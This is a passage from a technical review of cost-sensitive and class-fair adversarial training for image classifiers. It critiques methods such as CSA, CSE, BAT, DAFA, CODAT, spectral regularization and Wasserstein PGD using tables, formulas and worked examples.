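This is the cross-entropy gradient times a factor that grows with the probability of the right answer. With $c=10$, the factor is 10 when the network still gives the right class of an attacked image 90% probability, but only 1.1 when that probability has dropped to 1%. The images on which the attack works best therefore get almost no extra weight. Only the column, which covers images of other classes that might be mistaken for the protected one, makes the loss depend on which wrong answer the network gives.

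When $c=1$, CSA still adds the term $1-p_y$ to the loss, so it doesn't quite reduce to standard adversarial training, contrary to what Shen and colleagues write. The added term multiplies each example's gradient by $1+p_y$, which gives examples that the network handles well up to twice as much weight. The loss does treat all classes alike at $c=1$, so that setting would have been a good baseline for testing the effect of the costs.

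### Results for protected classes

Shen and colleagues trained a separate network to protect each of the ten classes in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, and reported each network's accuracy only on the class it protected. The networks were LeNets, a small early design with two convolutional layers. The table gives averages over the ten classes. CSE is a variant that trains only on clean images, and CW is the attack of Carlini and Wagner.

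| Training | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.9% | 53.8% | 16.4% | 0% |
| CSE | 65.6% | 60.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
| CSA | 79.8% | 62.0% | 46.3% | 0% |
| CSE with adversarial training | 90.4% | 66.9% | 45.1% | 0% |

CSA beats ordinary training by a wide margin under PGD, but so would almost any adversarially trained network. The tables omit the most important comparison, which is with a network trained on the same attacks without costs. The paper says such a network protects the chosen class less well than CSA, but gives no figures. The gain from 46.9% to 79.8% therefore combines the effects of adversarial training and the cost matrix, and the cost matrix's contribution could be small.

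The averages also hide some poor results. Under CW on MNIST, CSA did worse than no defence for the digit 0 (45.2% against 58.4%) and the digit 1 (69.3% against 90.4%). Under PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.2% for protected ships but only 21.5% for protected cats. For the digit 9, the ordinary network and CSE have the same accuracy to four decimal places under four of the six attacks, which looks like a copying error.

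The budgets may be smaller than they appear. Shen and colleagues list $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but before training they also divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. If the 0.3 applies to the rescaled values, it comes to about 0.09 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. That would explain how an undefended network could keep 46.9% of its accuracy under PGD, when even a single-step attack made Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended network misclassify most digits.

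The methods failed on CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues used a deeper network and protected three of the 100 classes, and no method exceeded 4.1% accuracy under any attack. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of controlling the weights of deep networks. This could explain why CSE failed, since it is designed to control the weights directly, but CSA's loss has no term for doing so.

### Gradient obfuscation and the zeros on CIFAR-10

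Every CIFAR-10 network in the study, defended or not, scored 0% under the CW attack. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient obfuscation, in which a network looks robust because its gradient is zero, random or misleading. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples, even when they lie well within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks designed to get around it.

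The logit gradient $p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k=y\}$ shows one way this can happen, since every component approaches 0 as $p_y$ approaches 1. Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation made a network's logits about 80 times larger, so the computer often rounded the gradient to exactly zero. It can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a network trained to recognise filled-in bubbles on ballots had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 bubbles tested. An attack can avoid the problem by using differences between logits, which keep changing after the probabilities have stopped.

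The CW attack does this, but it still follows gradients. Shen and colleagues describe it as independent of gradients, but the toolbox they used for their attacks, *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), lists it as gradient-based. Shen and colleagues also cite Athalye and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training obfuscates gradients, but that paper examined training against PGD and concluded that it does not. Training against a one-step attack can obfuscate gradients. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), it can produce a network on which the one-step attack works badly even though there are still adversarial examples nearby.

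The zeros have a simpler possible explanation. The original CW attack has no limit on perturbation size. It looks for the smallest change that works and counts as a success however large that change is, so it should defeat any classifier. Shen and colleagues state that all their perturbations stayed within an $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the toolbox's only version of CW is built for the $\ell_2$ norm, and they do not explain how they limited it. If they did not, any network should score 0%, and the zeros are no evidence of obfuscation. The MNIST results would then be the odd ones, because an undefended network should not recognise 90.4% of images of the digit 1 under an unlimited attack. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image when they attacked ordinary MNIST networks.

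If a limit did apply, the zeros are much more serious, because PGD would have missed adversarial examples for every image that CSA appeared to protect. A defence in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) showed such a gap, strongly resisting standard gradient attacks but having almost no accuracy against a version of PGD that uses differences between logits.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient obfuscation, one of which is a one-step attack that does better than an iterated one. The one-step attack does better against CSA on two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but by at most 1.5 points, which is too little to show whether CSA obfuscates gradients. Passing such checks would not rule out obfuscation either, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. A better test would be AutoAttack, introduced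 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It includes an attack on logit differences and another that uses no gradients, and applies a fixed budget throughout.

### CSE and the fuzziness formula

CSE, short for cost-sensitive adversarial extension, trains without adversarial examples. Its loss is the sum of three terms: cross-entropy, expected cost and a penalty on the network's convolutional weights, the parameters of the filters that scan the image. The first two terms use clean images, so the expected cost has little influence once the network fits its training data. Any extra robustness must then come mostly from the penalty.

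The penalty is based on an observation about LeNets. After adversarial training, most weights in the first convolutional layer lay close to zero and a few were large. Shen and colleagues call this the Min-Max property and try to produce it directly by minimising what they call fuzziness:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\rho_i\log\rho_i + (1-\rho_i)\log(1-\rho_i)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{|w_i|}}$$

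Fuzziness is lowest when $\rho_i$ is near 0 or 1 and highest when it is 1/2. Since $e^0 = 1$, a weight of zero gives $\rho_i = 1/2$, where fuzziness is highest, although the paper says that $\rho_i$ approaches 1 as a weight approaches zero. The formula appears to be a faulty revision of the one in *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (Shen, Chen and Wang, 2020), $\rho_i = 1/(1+|w_i|)$, which does approach 1.

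| Size of weight | Fuzziness, 2020 formula | Fuzziness, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.040 |

Under the 2020 formula, weights smaller than 1 shrink towards zero and larger ones grow. Under the 2021 formula, the derivative of one weight's fuzziness with respect to its size is $-|w|\,\rho(1-\rho)$, which is negative for every weight other than zero. Minimising fuzziness therefore pushes all these weights away from zero, though the method is supposed to push most of them towards it.

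The error is probably more than a misprint. Shen and colleagues report that fuzziness started at around 0.7 in their experiments, which they attribute to the random starting weights. Small random weights give almost exactly $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ under the 2021 formula, but much less under the older one.

Both papers also rely on a theorem that a network with mostly zero weights is less sensitive to changes in its input. The proof compares $\frac{1}{2}(1-\sum_j p_j)$ for one network with $q(1-\sum_j p_j)$ for the other, where $q$ is the small share of non-zero weights. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so both expressions are zero and the comparison doesn't show that either network is less sensitive.

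CSE nevertheless improved accuracy under PGD, from 46.9% to 65.6% on MNIST. Gradient obfuscation is a plausible reason, since larger convolutional weights tend to produce larger logits, and large logits made defensive distillation look robust. The smaller gain under CW, from 53.8% to 60.5%, fits this explanation but is weak evidence, given the doubts about that attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled down the inputs to the softmax before attacking distilled networks, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. Running the same attack on CSE would test how much of its apparent robustness is real.

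## Using the confusion matrix to choose which classes and pairs to protect

A defender who does not want to estimate how harmful each error would be can instead train harder on the classes and pairs with the most errors in an adversarial confusion matrix. Most research on uneven robustness since 2021 has taken this approach. It protects the pairs that the network confuses most often, but errors on those pairs are not always the most harmful.

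### Similar classes lose the most

Without robust training, the share of digits without a guarantee in Zhang and Evans's MNIST network was 100% for every pair. Uniform robust training reduced it to between 0.26% and about 10%, depending on the pair. The pairs with the highest remaining shares were mostly digits that look alike.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training is also uneven. Terzi and colleagues measured it with the "accuracy gap", the entry-by-entry absolute difference between the confusion matrices of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. They then correlated the gap with the distance between classes, which they measured with a linear classifier for MNIST and with WordNet for the photographs.

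| Dataset | Classes | Correlation between gap and distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | −0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | −0.22 |

A negative value means the confusion matrix changed most between close classes. The correlation weakens after MNIST partly because WordNet places birds far from airplanes, although their photographs look similar. The correlations may also be somewhat inflated. Every class is at distance zero from itself, and its diagonal entry in the gap holds its whole loss of accuracy, so including the diagonal makes a negative correlation almost automatic. Terzi and colleagues mention the diagonal when they explain the minus sign, which suggests they included it.

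A simpler experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Terzi and colleagues trained networks on two classes at a time. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much more when the classes were cats and dogs than when they were airplanes and horses. When they made one class about three times as common as the other, the cat and dog network never did better than guessing.

### Why the harder class pays

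*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same unevenness between whole classes. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained model misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. An adversarially trained model misclassified 34.8% of cats and 6.1% of cars on clean images, and 82.7% and 34.3% under attack. The dataset has equally many cats and cars, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the difference.

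Their explanation uses two bell-shaped clouds of points, one compact and one wide. In one dimension, let the compact class have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the wide class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A classifier picks a boundary and assigns every point left of it to the compact class. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves every point one unit towards the other class, so adversarial training finds the boundary that would be best if the means were −1 and 1.

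| Training | Boundary | Compact class, clean error | Wide class, clean error | Compact class, error under attack | Wide class, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0% here, as intended, by moving the boundary into the wide class. The points of the compact class lie close together, so a small shift protects many of them and exposes fewer points of the wide class. The two classes were almost equally exposed before adversarial training, but afterwards the wide class is three times as exposed as the compact one.

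In this model, a class is hard because its members vary a lot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that closeness to other classes matters more. They proved for a similar pair of clouds that as the clouds move apart, the wide class's error shrinks, and so does the difference between the two classes' errors. In the example above, moving the compact class from −2 to −4 cuts the errors under attack to 4.8% and 12.1%.

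Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. The same cat images formed the least robust class when the other four classes were animals and the most robust class when the other four were not. Across the ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others and showed no clear relation to the class's variance. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* reports that removing birds, cats, deer and dogs from the training and test data cut the worst class's robust error from 81.2% to 49.3%, while removing cars, frogs, ships and trucks only cut it to 80.5%.

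If closeness causes the trouble, a class's error rate leaves out something useful, namely which other class the boundary should move towards.

### From errors to weights

The simplest schemes use only each class's error rate. Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning (FRL) raises the loss weight and the training perturbation budget of any class whose error exceeds the average by more than a set margin. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) shifts weight towards the class that currently has the highest loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FRL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 25.8% but lowered average robust accuracy from 49.8% to 44.7%. WAT raised worst-class robust accuracy to 28.6% and lowered the average to 46.3%.

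Weights of this kind also depend on which images supply the errors. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not have the lowest on the test images. Reweighting by training errors made the two rankings agree even less. A held-out validation set is therefore a safer source of errors than the training images. The test set is unsuitable because a defender who picks the weakest pairs there and then reports progress on the same images will overstate the gain.

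### Balance Adversarial Training

Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), from 2022, was an early attempt to use the targets of the errors as well as their number. Its inner step differs from ordinary PGD training:

1. Perturb the image one PGD step at a time, and stop as soon as the network misclassifies it.
2. Keep the last version that the network still classified correctly and the first one that it got wrong. Both lie close to the decision boundary.
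3. Train the network to classify the last correct version correctly, and to give the first wrong version nearly the same probabilities as the clean image.
4. Add a penalty that pulls the probabilities for both versions towards a uniform distribution over the classes.

Stopping early gives easily attacked classes, such as cats, smaller perturbations. The uniform penalty discourages the network from putting all its errors in one wrong class.

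That penalty conflicts with a cost matrix. If a network mistakes most attacked cats for dogs, spreading the same number of errors evenly over the nine other classes makes it mistake more cats for trucks. Under a cost matrix with low costs for confusing one animal with another, the network would be worse than before.

The reported gains also depend on the attack. The original study used 20 steps of PGD and found a large improvement in both average and worst-class accuracy. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* retested BAT with stronger attacks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, BAT's average accuracy dropped from 41.6% under PGD to 24.6% under AutoAttack, while standard adversarial training dropped only from 53.2% to 47.3%. BAT's much larger drop suggests that it partly obfuscates its gradients, which a penalty that flattens the probabilities could plausibly cause.

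### Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial Training

Lee and colleagues' method, DAFA, moves weight between classes according to how similar they are. It builds on TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a multiple $\beta$ of the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. The procedure is:

1. Train with TRADES for 70 epochs.
2. For every class $i$, average the probabilities that the network gives to each class $j$ on attacked training images. Call this $p_i(j)$.
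3. For every two classes, find the harder one, which is the one with the lower $p_i(i)$.
4. Move weight from the easier class to the harder one, in proportion to how often the network takes the harder for the easier.
5. Train on with the new weights.

All weights start at 1, and the result for class $i$ is

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{p_i(i)<p_j(j)\}\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j) - \mathbf{1}\{p_i(i)>p_j(j)\}\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big)$$

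Suppose the average probability of the right answer is 0.4 for cats, 0.5 for dogs and 0.7 for trucks. The model assigns attacked cats a probability of 0.25 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and attacked dogs a probability of 0.01 for truck. Each class starts with a weight of 1. With $\lambda=1$, 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of weight moves from dogs to cats, 0.014 moves from trucks to cats, and 0.007 moves from trucks to dogs. The final weights are 1.139 for cats, 0.882 for dogs and 0.979 for trucks. A scheme based on error rates alone would take the most weight from trucks, even though this helps cats little.

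The weight multiplies both the cross-entropy and the perturbation budget in training, so cats are also trained against larger perturbations. Weighting the loss has the larger effect. It alone raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 28.1%, while weighting the budget alone raised it to 23.6%.

DAFA uses information about pairs of classes to set a single weight for each class. The lower weight for dogs weakens their protection against every wrong class, including trucks. It also sacrifices protection for dogs to protect cats, without accounting for whether mistaking a dog for a cat might be worse than the reverse.

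### Worst-class error as a matrix norm

Jin and colleagues kept the information about pairs. Take the adversarial confusion matrix with true classes as rows, set its diagonal to zero, and call the result $E$. Row $j$ then adds up to the robust error on class $j$, so

$$\text{worst-class robust error} = \max_j \sum_k E(j,k)$$

The largest row sum is a matrix norm. (Jin and colleagues put the true classes in columns and use the largest column sum.) It is closely related to the spectral norm $\|E\|_2$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, which is easier to analyse. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data,

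$$\max_j \sum_k E_{\text{new}}(j,k) \;\le\; \nu\,\|E_{\text{train}}\|_2 + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2 m}{(N_{\min}-8m)\,\gamma^2}\left[\Phi + \ln\frac{nN_{\min}}{\delta}\right]}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes, $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class in the training set, $n$ is the number of layers, and $\Phi$ is a quantity that grows with the network's weights and the perturbation budget. $E_{\text{train}}$ also counts an attacked image as an error if the true class leads by no more than a margin $\gamma$. The bound implies that a network will do well on its worst class if its training confusion matrix has a small spectral norm and its weights are not too large.

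The tightness of the bound depends partly on $\nu$, which can be as large as $\sqrt{m}$, or about 3.16 for ten classes. Jin and colleagues generated a million random confusion matrices and never found a value above 1.16. But random matrices have errors everywhere, and the method is meant for matrices whose errors are unevenly distributed. If a network fails on 81% of one class, spread evenly over the nine others, and never fails elsewhere, the spectral norm is 0.27 and $\nu$ is 3. In addition, the theorem covers $\ell_2$ attacks, while most of the experiments use $\ell_\infty$. The theorem is better read as motivation for the training method than as a guarantee for any particular network.

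The method adds a penalty for the spectral norm to the adversarial training loss. The entries of $E$ are counts of errors, which have no useful gradient, so Jin and colleagues replaced each one with a smooth loss $\ell_{jk}$ that measures how far the predictions are from the true label on images of class $j$ mistaken for $k$. The gradient of the penalty is then

$$\sum_{j\neq k} u_j v_k\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{jk}$$

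where $u$ and $v$ are the leading singular vectors of $E$, the directions along which it stretches most. The product $u_jv_k$ acts as a weight for the ordered pair $(j,k)$. In effect, the network's own errors fill in a cost matrix during training.

These weights can differ sharply from the error rates. Take three classes with the following errors under attack.

| True class | Taken for cat | Taken for dog | Taken for truck |
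|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Dog | 30% | 0 | 5% |
| Truck | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The weight is 0.97 for cats misclassified as dogs, 0.20 for cats misclassified as trucks and 0.10 for trucks misclassified as dogs. It is only 0.001 for dogs misclassified as cats, the second most common error in the table. The spectral norm depends mainly on the largest pattern of errors, here errors on cats and other classes misclassified as dogs, and very little on a separate pattern. As the errors on cats fall, the weights will shift to errors on dogs, but a defender who wants to protect dogs from the start cannot rely on this penalty.

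### Optimal class weights

Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT), the method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, returns to class weights but derives them from an optimisation problem. It looks for the weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible while staying within a set distance $\eta$ of equal weights, then trains the network against them. With $K$ classes, an average loss $R_k$ on class $k$, and $\bar R$ and $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ for the mean and variance of these losses, the solution is

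$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,\big(R_k-\bar R\big)\right)$$

Substituting the weights back gives a training loss of

$$\bar R + \sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The method therefore minimises the average loss plus a penalty for differences between classes. If three classes have losses of 1, 1 and 2.5 and $\eta = 0.5$, their weights are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the training loss is 2 instead of the average of 1.5.

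With $\eta = 0.5$, the formula gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and training would then push the network to do worse on that class. CODAT's weights also depend only on each class's total loss, not on which classes it is mistaken for, even though the paper shows that cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs are mostly mistaken for one another.

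### Average and worst-class results

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for small residual networks trained from scratch. The baseline is TRADES in the tests by Lee et al. and Jin et al., and standard PGD training in the others. Adaptive AutoAttack is a faster attack related to AutoAttack.

| Method | Tested in | Attack | Baseline: average, worst class | Method: average, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
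| BAT | *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* | PGD, 20 steps | 47.1%, 18.8% | 55.5%, 29.7% |
| BAT | Lee and colleagues | Adaptive AutoAttack | 49.8%, 21.3% | 45.9%, 17.8% |
| BAT | *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | AutoAttack | 47.0%, 18.8% | 44.9%, 21.9% |
| DAFA | Lee and colleagues | Adaptive AutoAttack | 49.8%, 21.3% | 49.1%, 30.5% |
| Spectral penalty | Jin and colleagues | AutoAttack | 49.1%, 20.7% | 49.7%, 34.9% |
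| CODAT | *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | AutoAttack | 47.0%, 18.8% | 46.6%, 32.3% |

Apart from BAT, the methods raise the worst class by 9 to 14 points and change the average by less than one point. This is good evidence that a network can perform much more evenly across classes with little loss in the average. The results are weaker evidence for ranking the methods, partly because Lee and colleagues averaged three training runs over their last five epochs, while Jin and colleagues report their best results. Each class also has only 1,000 test images, so a worst-class figure near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The spectral penalty leads FAAL, the next-best method in the same test at 33.7%, by less than that.

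The penalty also works on networks that are already robust. Two epochs of further training raised the worst-class accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network from 35.1% to 39.3%, while average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7%.

With more classes the gains almost disappear. On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3% and CODAT raised it from 1% to 2%. Each class has 100 test images, so both gains amount to about one image. CODAT's authors nonetheless score this result higher than their gain of 13.5 points on CIFAR-10. Their fairness elasticity coefficient is

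$$\exp\left(\text{relative gain in worst-class accuracy} - \text{relative loss in average accuracy}\right)$$

which comes to 2.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.03 on CIFAR-10, because going from 1% to 2% counts as a doubling. Absolute figures for both accuracies are more informative.

### When one wrong class takes most of the errors

Errors on a class often go mainly to one other class. In *Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) count how many attacked images from each true class flip to each wrong class. They then use the most common wrong class as the target of the training attack, and scale the true class's perturbation budget by the share of its images that flip to that target. This keeps one pair from each row of the confusion matrix, whereas DAFA and CODAT reduce the whole row to a class weight.

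Errors can also collect in one column of the confusion matrix, when a network mistakes many classes for the same one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern after adversarial training on aerial and satellite images that record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands and are used to classify land cover. On images of Pavia in Italy, many classes were mistaken for meadows, and bare soil accounted for a disproportionate share of these errors. Errors on two sets of ordinary optical images were not concentrated in this way.

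The likely reason is that attacks make the classes' spectra more alike. Zhang and colleagues treated each class's average spectrum as a vector and measured its average angle to the others. Under attack, the angle fell from 65° to 50° for meadows and from 71° to 54° for bare soil.

Their remedy, AT-HARL, adds two reweighted losses. One divides each class's loss by its spectral angle, so that classes with similar spectra count for more. The other multiplies the average loss of class $c$ by

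$$\frac{1}{1-d_c}$$

where $d_c$ is the share of all misclassified examples that the network assigned to $c$ in the previous epoch. This factor seems to point the wrong way. If 60% of all errors end up as meadows, the loss on true meadows gets a factor of 2.5, which should encourage the network to predict meadows even more often. Raising the weight of bare soil would make more sense.

AT-HARL nevertheless raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.9% to 76.9% on Pavia, from 27.5% to 31.6% on Houston and from 77.8% to 89.5% on Washington. On Houston, accuracy under 50-step PGD rose much more, from 34.2% to 52.0%, so part of the PGD gain may come from gradients that mislead the attack. Zhang and colleagues do not report worst-class accuracy, so it is unclear whether the bare soil class became more robust.

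### Work in 2026

Several newer methods deal with datasets in which some classes are rare. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) is based on the observation that a rare class can be easy to separate while a more common one stays vulnerable because it overlaps with others. The method regularly attacks a subset of the training data and scores each class by how far its accuracy falls below the mean and how often its images are assigned to other classes. It smooths the scores with a moving average because results for rare classes are noisy, then uses them to set the loss weight and the TRADES coefficient $\beta$ of each class. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) gives rare classes larger perturbation budgets in training, by an amount that depends on how unequal the class sizes are.

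*GF-Score* (2026) measures differences in robustness between classes without retraining or attacking the network, so a defender could use it to check whether a model needs any of these methods. None of them accounts for the consequences of an error.

### Frequency and harm

The most frequent errors may not be the most harmful, as in the earlier example of the cheque forger, where turning a digit $j$ into a larger digit $k$ has a cost of $(k-j)^2$. The percentages are the shares of digits without a guarantee in Zhang and Evans's uniformly trained network.

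| | High cost | Low or no cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Often confused** | 4 taken for 9: 10.08%, cost 25 | 9 taken for 4: about 10%, cost 0 |
| **Rarely confused** | 1 taken for 9: 0.26%, cost 64 | 0 taken for 2: 0.92%, cost 4 |

A method that chooses pairs by frequency would treat the two pairs in the top row the same, even though the forger gains nothing by turning a 9 into a 4. It would also neglect the pair with the highest cost in the table.

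Multiplying the share by the cost is a reasonable way to set priorities if the attacker can't choose inputs. The product is 2.5 for a 4 taken for a 9 and 0.17 for a 1 taken for a 9. But a forger with a large pile of cheques can choose. The 0.26% of 1s taken for 9s is three of the 1,135 test images of a 1, and the forger needs only one success. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring against an attacker who selects inputs, and the cost should count for more than it does in the product.

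Fairness between classes is a separate aim. Improving the robustness of the weakest class makes sense when every class matters equally and nobody knows which one an attacker will choose. Jin and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that is robust for inanimate objects and weak for people. Worst-class training would help there, but only because people are the weakest class. If they were the second weakest, their robustness might not improve.

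### Protect the most confused pairs or give them up?

The argument for protecting the most frequently confused pairs is that they account for most errors. If a model classifies half of all attacked cat images as dogs, preventing it from mistaking cats for trucks will not make the cat class robust. Lee and colleagues' results support this argument, since moving the boundary between similar classes raised worst-class accuracy with little loss in average accuracy.

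Terzi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They designed their training algorithm to seek robustness between dissimilar classes and leave the boundaries between similar ones mostly alone. Separating similar classes requires a complicated boundary, and adversarial training flattens boundaries, so training for robustness between similar classes destroys the network's ability to tell them apart. The researchers also consider confusing similar classes mostly harmless. A self-driving car does no damage by mistaking a cat for a dog, but it may kill somebody if it fails to recognise a person.

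Zhang and Evans give some idea of the tradeoff. They trained one MNIST network to protect the ten most vulnerable pairs of classes and another to protect ten random pairs.

| Protected pairs | Robust error, uniform training | Robust error, cost-sensitive training | Relative reduction | Images made safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most vulnerable | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% | 248 |
| Ten random | 5.01% | 2.18% | 56% | 199 |

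Defending the vulnerable pairs reduced their error by a smaller proportion, as Terzi and colleagues would expect, but still made more images safe. A single confused pair, however, was easy to defend. Training only against 4 being taken for 9 cut that error from 10.08% to 1.02%. This was a larger relative reduction than for 0 taken for 2, a much less vulnerable pair, where the error fell from 0.92% to 0.31%. The difficulty seems to come from defending many confused pairs at once, especially both directions of the same confusion, since moving the boundary between 4 and 9 to protect one digit exposes the other.

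MNIST results may overstate the case for protection, because even 4s and 9s are fairly distinct. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) offers some support for easing off on harder images. Its method limits how closely the network fits hard examples, and on CIFAR-10 this improved robustness on both the five easy classes and the five hard ones (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). Evidently, a difficult class can be helped without training harder on its difficult examples.

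Terzi and colleagues' argument is strongest when similar classes are harmless to confuse, and it fails when confusing them is dangerous, as with malignant and benign moles. A defender can use the confusion matrix to predict that such a pair will be hard to protect, but needs the cost matrix to decide whether to protect it anyway. A defender who doesn't need to distinguish a pair like cat and dog could also merge the two classes before training, which removes both confusions and the need to defend the boundary between them.

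## Aiming the training attack at costly classes

Costs and weights in the training loss apply only to the examples that the training attack produces. If the attack never moves a ransomware file towards "legitimate", the network gets almost no training against that mistake, however high its cost. Some methods therefore put the costs into the inner maximisation, where they affect which perturbation the network trains on.

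### How an untargeted attack misses a costly class

Suppose an attacker can change a ransomware file only along one line, by an amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the network's logits are

$$z_{\text{ransomware}} = 2, \qquad z_{\text{adware}} = 1 + 3\delta, \qquad z_{\text{legitimate}} = 0.5 - 2\delta$$

The last column of the table uses the costs from the earlier example, 4 for adware and 10 for "legitimate".

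| $\delta$ | Prediction | Probabilities (ransomware, adware, legitimate) | Cross-entropy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ransomware | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 1 | adware | 0.12, 0.88, 0.004 | 2.13 | 3.5 |
| −1 | legitimate | 0.37, 0.01, 0.62 | 0.98 | 6.2 |

The attack can reach both wrong classes, but cross-entropy is highest at $\delta = 1$, so an untargeted attack that starts from the original file makes the classifier label it adware. An attack with a random start ends at "legitimate" about 41% of the time. Restarting it several times doesn't help, because the attacker keeps the result with the highest loss, which is adware. An untargeted attack that solves the inner maximisation better therefore misses the costly mistake, "legitimate", more reliably.

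Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used a similar example to show that PGD can miss a reachable wrong class even when it is the only one. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Untargeted PGD with two random starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could get misclassified, but on only 92.39% of those with a single reachable wrong class. Attacking each wrong class separately always succeeded, and they proved that it always will for linear classifiers. There is no such proof for deep networks, but the same attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, the lowest figure on its leaderboard at the time.

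On real images, the easiest wrong class for an attack to reach is usually one similar to the right class. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) divided the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles. When untargeted PGD fooled an adversarially trained network, the wrong answer was in the same group as the right one 76% of the time, compared with about half if wrong answers were random. Without any attack, the share was 84% of the network's mistakes. Only a minority of the examples from the standard training attack are therefore relevant to a defender who wants to stop animals from being classified as vehicles.

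For testing, Ma and colleagues instead run a targeted attack on each class in the other group until one succeeds. That takes up to four attacks for an image of an animal and six for an image of a vehicle, so using this method in training would make it several times slower. Their defence avoids the slowdown by training one network to distinguish only the groups, and further networks to distinguish the classes within each group. With two groups, an untargeted attack on the first network can cause only one error, which is the costly one. This works when the costly pairs are exactly those that cross between groups. The defence cannot protect a single pair of classes, or guard against confusion in one direction more than the other.

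### Wasserstein PGD

Terzi and colleagues handle an arbitrary row of costs with a single attack per image. Their algorithm, Wasserstein PGD (WPGD), comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another as cheaply as possible. The material here is probability. The network spreads one unit of it over the $m$ classes, while the correct label puts the whole unit on the true class. If moving a unit between classes $j$ and $k$ costs $C(j,k)^p$, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions $q$ and $q'$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

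$$W(q,q') = \min_{\pi}\sum_{j,k}\pi(j,k)\,C(j,k)^p$$

Here $\pi(j,k)$ is the amount the plan moves from $j$ to $k$. The exponent $p$ is a setting of the method and is unrelated to the probabilities $p_k$.

Finding the cheapest plan generally takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of classes. But a label with all its probability on one class, known as a one-hot label, leaves no choice of plan, since everything has to go to the true class $y$. The distance is then

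$$W = \sum_k C(y,k)^p\,p_k$$

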